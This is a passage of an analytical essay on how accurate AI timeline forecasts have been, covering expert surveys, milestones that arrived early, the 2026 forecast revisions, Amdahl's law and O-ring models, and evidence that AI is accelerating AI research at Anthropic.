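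Most of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The fifty years ended in 2022, so about three in five were too early, and the others may still be right. Muehlhauser also found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems. The failed hype about human-level AI therefore came largely from one period, 1956 to 1973.

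### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) made a more systematic check in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using 257 published predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the middle of a range, or the year by which the forecaster gave even odds if there was one. He left the date unchanged if it was for AI a little above or below human level.

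The predictions often differed by fifty years, and seven of the dates fell after 2100. Forecasters most often put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a joke theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The theory failed, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check came within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

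Their most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, with about a third of each group choosing a date 16 to 25 years off. This finding rested on an error, which Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column for whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument, so people such as Hans Moravec appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, confirmed the error and blamed a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by whether the forecaster was an expert.

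| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they seem to differ. People who choose to work on AGI presumably do so partly because they think it is feasible. Their forecasts could therefore be too early because the field attracts optimists, even if nobody overlooks hidden skills.

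Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012. All fifteen were too early, but they could not have failed in any other way, because human-level AI had not yet arrived. Someone who said in 1990 that it would take a century might be wrong by sixty years, but would not appear on any list of failures until it arrived. To find out whether forecasters tend to predict too early or too late, we have to look at forecasts of events that have already happened.

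### Milestones that arrived ahead of schedule

Many narrower milestones have happened, and forecasters often expected them much too late.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a top professional at Go | Rémi Coulom, author of a leading Go program, in 2014 | about 2024 | 2016 |
| Score about 50% on MATH | Professional forecasters, in 2021 | 2025 | 2022 |
| Win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters, in 2022 | 2035 | 2025 |
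| The same | AI experts, in 2022 | 2030 | 2025 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, in December 2024 | about 2054 | 2026 |

MATH is a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best score on it for each of the next four years. They expected about 13% by June 2022, but the score was 50%. The Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events. The last row comes from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that Todd reports.

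Todd made the same mistake, though he was more optimistic than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He now thinks he misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but it looks like almost nothing.

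The table is a biased sample, because most of its rows are about mathematics, where AI has advanced unusually fast. Choosing a different set of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the loudest public predictions, and by August it had settled five. The one success was an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The four misses were all too early:

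- Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists
- Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce that year
- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, on AI writing 90% of code

The successful forecast was about a test, while most of the failed ones were about AI replacing workers or joining them. Five forecasts are too few to conclude much from this difference, especially since widely publicized predictions tend to be bold.

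The error can also be moderate. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might become superhuman. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later checked its numerical predictions for 2025. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate later raised to about 75%. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. Todd likewise found that when company leaders said something was six months away, it generally took six to 18 months.

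### A survey that looked right and one that didn't

The largest set of forecasts of named milestones comes from a 2016 survey by Katja Grace, in which she asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. The blogger Scott Alexander graded their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, including some still unmet. The researchers had picked the right year, 2023, for AI that could write a high school history essay. They were badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure AI would have mastered by then.

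Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different researchers, and this time the forecasts looked badly wrong. Nine milestones had come earlier than expected, and none on time or late. ChatGPT, released a few months after the survey, met five milestones that the researchers had thought were four to ten years away. The researchers also gave future dates for things that had already happened. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but their median date for AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027.

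The score of nine to nothing is less damning than it sounds. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so when Alexander graded it in 2023, no forecast could yet have turned out too early. Armstrong and Sotala's fifteen failures have the opposite problem, because none of those forecasts could yet have turned out too late. Better evidence of a real error is that eight milestones had already arrived before the date by which researchers gave them even a 10% chance. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive that early.

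The score also depends on who decides whether AI has reached a milestone. Alexander calls this "hard and subjective", and used three judges for some of the decisions. In his first list, AI has learned to transcribe speech as well as a person and to build a 3D scene from a video, but in his second it has done neither. If AI had done neither, four of the 2016 researchers' milestones came early and six late, instead of six each. StarCraft is also doubtful. DeepMind's program AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players in 2019, but Alexander lists beating the best players as something AI had still not done.

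Alexander suspects that many respondents were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as three for something easy and fifty for something hard. If they do this every time someone asks, their predicted dates will move one year later every year. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical date moved three years later, so he places respondents about halfway between keeping their dates fixed and always giving the same number of years. The habit did no harm in 2016, when several of the middling tasks really were about six years away. By 2022 some of those tasks were months away or already done, but researchers still gave about the same number of years.

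A few forecasts, however, moved much earlier. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. The proofs of autumn 2026 came 11 years before the second forecast date.

### How the date for human-level AI has moved

Grace's surveys had two questions about human-level AI: when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the median answers, including those from a third survey in 2023.

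| Survey | Every task | Distance from the survey | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |

The most recent comparable figure is the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050, from spring 2026. It comes from a different panel and leaves out physical work, so it doesn't show that researchers' forecasts have stopped changing.

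Between 2016 and 2023, the date researchers forecast for AI being able to do every task moved 14 years earlier. If they had kept discovering hidden requirements they had not allowed for, the date should have moved later, as Good's did. The change counts against the idea that experts today are repeating the mistakes of the 1960s, although the 2016 date could still have been too early.

The gap between the two questions is harder to explain away. Machines that can do every task could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2016 respondents put it 77 years later. They had considered a list of particular occupations before answering the question about all of them. Perhaps picturing a surgeon or a salesperson at work reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not. That would support the claim that people leave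 out much of what intelligence involves until something prompts them. But the list may instead have made them exaggerate the difficulties, and the survey can't show which answer was nearer the truth.

Other forecasts have shifted even more. Alexander describes a Metaculus question about general AI where the forecast started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3 came out. It then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, and fell again in April 2022 after Google published a model that mostly confirmed existing trends. Cotra's 2020 estimate, based on the computing power needed to train something like a brain, gave a median of 2052, which she revised to 2040 two years later. A bias of a few years in either direction would be hard to detect among swings this large.

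### Asking how far AI has come

The economist Robin Hanson thought he could get better answers by asking researchers about the past. Starting in about 2012, he asked about a dozen AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. Most said 5% to 10%, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

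The extrapolation did badly. Neural networks began to transform image recognition in the same year, and language followed within a decade. The question is still appealing, because people know more about their own subfield's last twenty years than about the whole field's next forty. Hanson's researchers were also unlikely to be expert beginners, given how much they thought was left to learn.

The problem is the assumption that progress will continue at the same rate. A subfield that covers 5% of the distance in twenty years will need another 380 years at that pace, but only about 29 if the pace doubles every five years. Hanson did ask about acceleration, but his sample was small and informal. In Grace's 2016 survey, about two thirds of researchers thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first. Awareness of how much is left to learn can therefore lead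 forecasters to predict dates that are much too late.

### How people could be wrong in both directions

A forecaster can expect individual skills too late and human-level AI too early. Suppose human-level AI needs ten skills, and she expects each skill in 2040 and human-level AI in 2045. Nine of the skills arrive in 2030 and the last in 2060. Her forecasts were ten years too late for the nine skills and 15 years too early for human-level AI. Anyone checking her record in the 2030s would think she was simply too pessimistic, because her optimism about the last skill would not show until 2040.

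Named skills may also arrive early because once researchers build a benchmark for a skill, developers can train for it and publicize their scores. Skills that nobody has named don't get this attention. Todd's review partly fits this explanation, because forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but were mostly right that AI would not have had large effects on employment or economic growth by now. However, those effects also depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI.

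A simpler explanation is that different people made the two errors. The forecasts that whole jobs would disappear came mostly from company heads and famous scientists, while the forecasts that put benchmark results too late came mostly from surveyed researchers and superforecasters. The first group may just expect faster AI progress in general than the second.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need forecasts of both kinds from the same people. They could ask each person how likely AI is to pass certain tests by a fixed date, and how likely it is to be doing certain whole jobs by then. At the deadline they would count every forecast, including those for things that had not happened. Suppose there were 100 tests and 100 jobs, each given a 50% chance. If AI had passed 70 of the tests but was doing only 30 of the jobs, that would look like the double error. If the forecasters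 were merely inaccurate, both totals should be near 50, and if the questions were independent, chance would rarely move either total by more than ten.

However, the questions wouldn't be independent. ChatGPT alone met five of the nine milestones that came early in Alexander's second grading, so those five should count as closer to one surprise than five. If 100 questions contain only as much information as ten independent ones, a score of 70 could easily be luck. A convincing test would have to run for years and cover several generations of AI.

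Some forecasts of when AI will do whole jobs can soon be checked. In 2025 two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, told Patel that by the end of 2026 an AI would be able to do people's taxes, including finding the receipts, emailing people for missing invoices and submitting the form. In an essay that June for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel gave even odds of AI doing a small business's taxes by 2028.

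### The forecasts of November 2026

Several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026. The largest change came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published that scenario, they thought 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their even-odds dates were somewhat later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his even-odds date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for a system that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. Lifland and colleagues explain that in November they all came to expect that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

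Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then extended recent trends in several ways, and nearly all of them gave a date between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

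The group does account for hidden difficulty, by trying to measure it. One of its models represents research taste as a growing quantity and extrapolates the trend. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automatic programming, or whether any finite one would. This is close to Newman's worry about large projects. They responded by looking for other measures, mainly how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

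Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group has gone slightly too far, and puts the chance that an AI able to replace the best researchers will arrive in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He also complains that many people were only catching up with evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier, which is a fair point about how abruptly these dates move. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article about AI speeding up research and perhaps starting a runaway loop, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

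Patel's change of mind is more revealing, because he had spent about a year and a half arguing that a particular skill was missing. In his June 2025 essay he complained that language models do not get better with practice as an employee does. He compared using one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. He also thought AGI would either come this decade or become less likely each year after it, because companies could not keep quadrupling the computing power used in training every year.

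One of the people behind *AI 2027* agreed with most of the essay in the comments but expected continual learning by the end of 2028, because AI that could program would speed up the research needed to achieve it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI's weaknesses in learning were a matter of degree. He said models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples, but were improving in both respects.

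By November 2026 Patel had accepted something close to the first reply. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of mathematics, where models had gone from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving the Navier–Stokes problem. He thinks AI research suits the models even better, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method produces a better model, which it can test.

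Patel still considers the missing skill important. Eleven days later he said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 could not be his video editor. He now expects AIs that do research to find a way for AI to learn on the job, sooner than he used to expect people to find it. He had put even odds on AI having that skill by 2032, so the change is smaller than the headlines suggest.

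Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives AI about a 20% chance of overtaking every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI researchers could make a decade's progress in six months without much more computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects present weaknesses, such as needing too much data, to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI runs the research.

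Erdil has long thought that full automation requires more than intelligence. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Metacast's transcript of an earlier interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu, compares it with the Industrial Revolution, which required more horsepower but also changes in farming, transport, law and finance. Even an AI with every human skill would face this kind of hidden difficulty, because it lies outside the machine. Two forecasters can therefore agree about which skills AI lacks, even if one's date for full automation is much later than the other's date for human-level AI.

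Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed. The researchers Grace surveyed in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021, while those surveyed in 2022 expected this by 2027.

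## Whether AI can work around the missing skills

A missing skill delays AI only where no other method works. Chess programs can beat any grandmaster without thinking like one, and office work may have similar shortcuts. AI companies can also use their existing AI to help develop the missing skills, which may be much faster than having people do it unaided.

### Unhuman methods

Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, argues that machines overtake people at a task when engineers find a new method that suits computers. Multiplication is the extreme case. A cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Each multiplication takes only a few million tiny steps, but there was no evolutionary pressure for brains to be good at it.

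Brains are better suited to chess, so computers took longer to win. IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 specially designed chips to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and it won only two of the six games, drawing three and losing one. Today Stockfish, a free program, could run on a laptop and would easily beat Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player ever. Stockfish examines far more lines of play than a person can, but it also uses a neural network to judge positions. So even in chess, brute force did not completely replace judgement, though a computer needed only modest judgement to play well once it could apply that judgement millions of times.

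Newman thought the language models of early 2025 were succeeding at bar exams and hard mathematics in much the same way, by making up for weaker judgement with speed and a huge memory. This works best when a computer can score each attempt. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test where Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast on average.

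Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' solution didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

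AI seems able to complete much longer software engineering (SWE) tasks when the results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively puts the 50% time horizon for such tasks at between a month and several years as of March 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, on its own mix of tasks, was about 12 hours. Part of the difference may come from spending, because Redwood's estimate lets the AI spend as much as a person would cost. Redwood's estimate is also much lower at a 90% success rate.

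Newman listed things that nobody would ask an AI to do in early 2025, including raising a child, running a company, managing a large project and learning on the job. None of these can be scored quickly, and nobody can raise a child a thousand times and keep the best result. He also mentioned ARC-AGI's visual puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 92% of one set, but at about $2,900 per puzzle, whereas Newman could usually see the main idea in five to ten seconds. He took this to mean that engineers had not yet found a method that suited computers.

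He did not know whether AI's judgement was improving or whether developers were just getting more out of the same judgement. If it was improving, he thought, AI might soon surpass people even at work that needs deep judgement, as it has at chess. The proofs of autumn 2026 suggest that AI's judgement has improved, at least in mathematics.

### Whether human intelligence is general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people don't have general intelligence. They think evolution made us good at what survival required, and that we feel general because we can't see our blind spots. They also use Carlsen as an example. A programmer can fairly easily write a program that beats him, so they say he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

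Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the paper's authors, had already made this argument in public. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected that a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that with what people do have they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are mostly answering different questions, since Hassabis means what a brain could learn without limits rather than what it can learn in a lifetime.

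The paper recommends building specialists, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It supports this with a theorem that no single learning method is best for every problem. The theorem is a weak reason to expect specialists to do better at human work, because it covers all possible problems, including patternless ones that nobody will need to solve, while human jobs have a great deal in common. Claude wasn't built as a specialist in number theory, but versions of it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and also write most of Anthropic's code.

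Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right about people, their argument gives no reason to expect human-level AI sooner. Human-level AI has to do what people do, no matter how odd a selection of all possible tasks that is. If the human mind is a bundle of special skills, developers may have more separate things to get right. The paper does support caring less about when human-level AI arrives, because an AI could be extremely useful without matching people at everything.

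### Amdahl's law

The cap of about 56% on how far faster coding alone could raise software releases was an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with several processors. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI does 90 hours of a 100-hour job ten times as fast, those 90 hours shrink to 9, but the other 10 stay the same. The whole job then takes 19 hours, so it is about 5.3 times as fast. The table gives the overall speed-up for other values.

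| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI can do 90% of the work, making it infinitely fast speeds up the whole job only slightly more than making it 100 times as fast. Any further large gain has to come from speeding up the remaining tenth. People who think AI lacks hidden skills would expect that tenth to be the work that requires them.

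Newman applied the law to *AI 2027* in an essay called *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. *AI 2027* estimated how long each step towards superintelligence would take people working without AI, then divided that time by the speed-up it expected from AI. It expected an AI vastly better than the best human at AI research to speed up progress 250 times. By Amdahl's law, this is possible only if no more than 0.4% of the work continues at its old pace. Newman pointed out that developing AI also involves cleaning data, designing tests, looking after training runs and checking for safety, and that some of these activities would surely be harder to automate than others. In his experience, the law often starts to limit progress at speed-ups as small as two times.

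Readers replied that Newman had misread the milestones. An AI counted as a superhuman researcher only if it could do the whole job of the best human researcher, so the milestone already included the awkward activities. Newman agreed that most of his objection rested on this misunderstanding. But if some activities are hard to automate, AI will still take longer to reach the milestone, and the 250-fold speed-up will start later.

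### When one weak task spoils the rest

Amdahl's law is about time, but a missing skill can also ruin the quality of the result. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of this, which he named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Output depends on the quality of every task multiplied together:

output = B × q<sub>1</sub> × q<sub>2</sub> × … × q<sub>n</sub>,

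where each q lies between 0 and 1, and B is what the work would be worth if every task went perfectly.

Suppose a job has 20 tasks and its output is found by multiplying their qualities together. An AI that does 19 of the tasks at a quality of 0.99 and the last at 0.5 produces 41% of the maximum. Making the 19 good tasks perfect would raise its output by only about a fifth, while bringing the weak one up to 0.99 would nearly double it. An AI with 95% of the skills can therefore produce less than half as much as a person who does all 20 tasks perfectly.

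The obvious remedy is to have a person do the task the AI does poorly. Autor used Kremer's model in 2015 to argue that automating some steps makes the remaining human ones more valuable (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022). Gans and Goldfarb add in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) that people can move their time to those steps. For example, an accountant might spend an hour gathering a client's figures and an hour advising the client. If software gathers the figures just as well, she can spend both hours on the advice. If the advice improves in proportion to the time spent on it, the client gets twice the value.

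People get better at the tasks they keep, so a machine has to meet a higher standard to take over the next one. A firm may then find that automating one more task isn't worthwhile, even though automating several at once is. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that estimates based on the share of a job's tasks that AI can do will exaggerate how many people it replaces.

Firms can also rearrange the work around what AI does well. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps and lets AI do several in a row without a person in between. If AI can do steps 2 to 5 of a six-step job, a person hands the work over once and checks it once. If it can do only steps 1, 3 and 5, a person has to take over after each. A firm may even give AI a step that a person does better, if it falls between two that AI does well and handing it to a person would take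 too much trouble. As the model predicts, the steps AI carries out in the paper's data tend to come in runs, and AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered.

If a missing skill is needed in the middle of a run of tasks, it can keep AI from taking over the tasks around it as well. When AI acquires that skill, it can take over the whole run at once. A forecaster would see years of small gains and then a jump.

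It is hard to measure how tightly different kinds of work depend on one another. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents the dependence between human and AI labour by a single fixed number, though its designers expect the real pattern to be much richer. In a research note, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, draws some evidence from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before 2025.

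Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and that every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and of everything else. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only spend all their hours on the other half, which would double the research they finish. They would need only twice as much code, so an eightfold rise would make no sense. Kwa concludes that the other half of the work isn't such a strict limit. In a standard model where more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another, research output rises by

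8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8.

The argument is weakest in assuming that eight times as much code means eight times as much useful code. In a trial with programmers in early 2025, AI code seemed to be about 1.8 times as long as human code, though the estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for that lowers the estimated gain in research to a factor of about two. Kwa also mentions programs that people write only because AI makes it easy, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project, and concedes that coding with AI may just be more fun. Kwa's central guess is that coding agents make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive, but others at METR disagree.

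All these workarounds need a person to do the part that AI can't. They help a company get more from AI that is below human level, but they don't bring it up to human level.

### AI that works on its own gaps

AI might still gain the missing skills soon if it speeds up the research needed to build them. The best evidence that it does is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

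METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

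METR guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that growth in its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when AI companies began to build models that reason at length. Claude was writing no more than a few percent of Anthropic's code at the time. METR's comparison period starts just before that jump, so the new acceleration comes on top of the earlier one, but another good idea, like reasoning at length, could in principle have caused part of it.

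Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point. That is easier because METR took no payment and, as Mowshowitz notes, its team had not expected much acceleration. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

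Doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out like this:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double progress overall.
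2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work, so the researchers must get through four to nine times as much.
3. The easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough guess is ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Kwa's 2.5 is much lower, but it covers only help with coding in the spring. If Cotra is right, Amdahl's law implies that the parts of research AI has not sped up used to take no more than a tenth of a researcher's time. With Kwa's figure, they could have taken up to 40%. This gap shows how little anyone knows about the size of the missing part, even in the occupation AI companies understand best.

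The acceleration may also not help with some of the missing skills. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. In his essay on Amdahl's law, Newman doubts that automating research would by itself overcome the difficulty of scoring other kinds of work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

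### Research taste as an input

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* had an answer to Amdahl's law that depends on research taste. They treat progress roughly as

progress per year = experiments per year × progress per experiment,

and a researcher with better taste gets more progress from each experiment. Suppose that running experiments takes half of researchers' time and that AI can't speed it up at all. By Amdahl's law, AI could at best double the number of experiments by doing everything else instantly. But if it also chose experiments that taught researchers three times as much, progress would be six times as fast. Better taste gets around the slow half of the work by making less of it necessary.

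One of the forecasters told Newman that taste was probably the key skill and that it carried over fairly well between fields. Newman objected that choosing better experiments is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire well after it learns to run them. He also doubted that progress is a simple product of two factors, because so many activities contribute to it.

If taste improves slowly, AI can still speed up research by doing more of it, but with diminishing returns. If work and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, ten times the work with the same computers gives only about 3.2 times the progress in algorithms, and ten times the progress would take 100 times the work.

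Anthropic argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste. People would spend most of their time choosing directions, which used to be a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. If choosing directions was 5% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 20. That would be extraordinary, but the speed-up could not keep compounding unless Claude also took over some of the choosing. Anthropic reports early signs that Claude's research judgement is improving, though another copy of Claude did the grading.

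Other things could also stop the acceleration. In July, two researchers at METR (2026) listed shortages of data, computing power and experiments, and the possibility that AI gets good at research without getting better at much else. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. Forethought, a research group, expects two obstacles to slow progress, a fixed supply of computing power and the months it takes to train each new model. But it points out that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient.

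The more AI speeds up AI research, the less the hidden skills matter. The *AI 2027* forecasters allowed 95 years of unaided human work for the last step of their model, from an AI vastly better than people at AI research to one much better at every cognitive task. At 250 times the human pace, that work would take under five months. If they had overlooked so many skills that the true figure was 285 years, it would take about 14 months, and their forecast would be off by only nine months. At ten times the human pace, the same oversight would make the forecast wrong by 19 years.

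However, some learning may have to happen in real time, because somebody has to wait to see how a drug trial or a year-long project turns out. If 1% of the 95 years can't be sped up, that alone adds more than 11 months.

### Matching people and transforming the world

The argument about hidden skills concerns when AI will match people at everything. Many people who ask about timelines want to know when AI will be able to transform research or the economy, which could happen decades earlier. In November 2026, AI was apparently doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic while Patel was complaining that it couldn't work as his video editor.

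If AI can do only 90% of the work, it hasn't matched people, and Amdahl's law caps the gain at a factor of ten. But a laboratory that made ten years' progress every year would still transform its field. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI's abilities never improve again. It says Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in important software within weeks, so repairing flaws became the slow part of the work.

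*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how far apart the two dates could be. In the model, AI needs data to take over each task, and the last tasks are always slow to automate. Even if AI eventually takes over everything, the share of tasks that people still do shrinks only as a power of time. For example, if it shrank in proportion to 1/t, people would still do 10% of tasks after ten years and 1% after a hundred. The economy still grows explosively, because the automated part builds more and more capital. Wages stagnate in the long run, so people could keep a few tasks for a century without sharing much in the growth.

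The order could also be reversed if, as Erdil expects, the economy needs years to adapt to an AI that already has every human skill.
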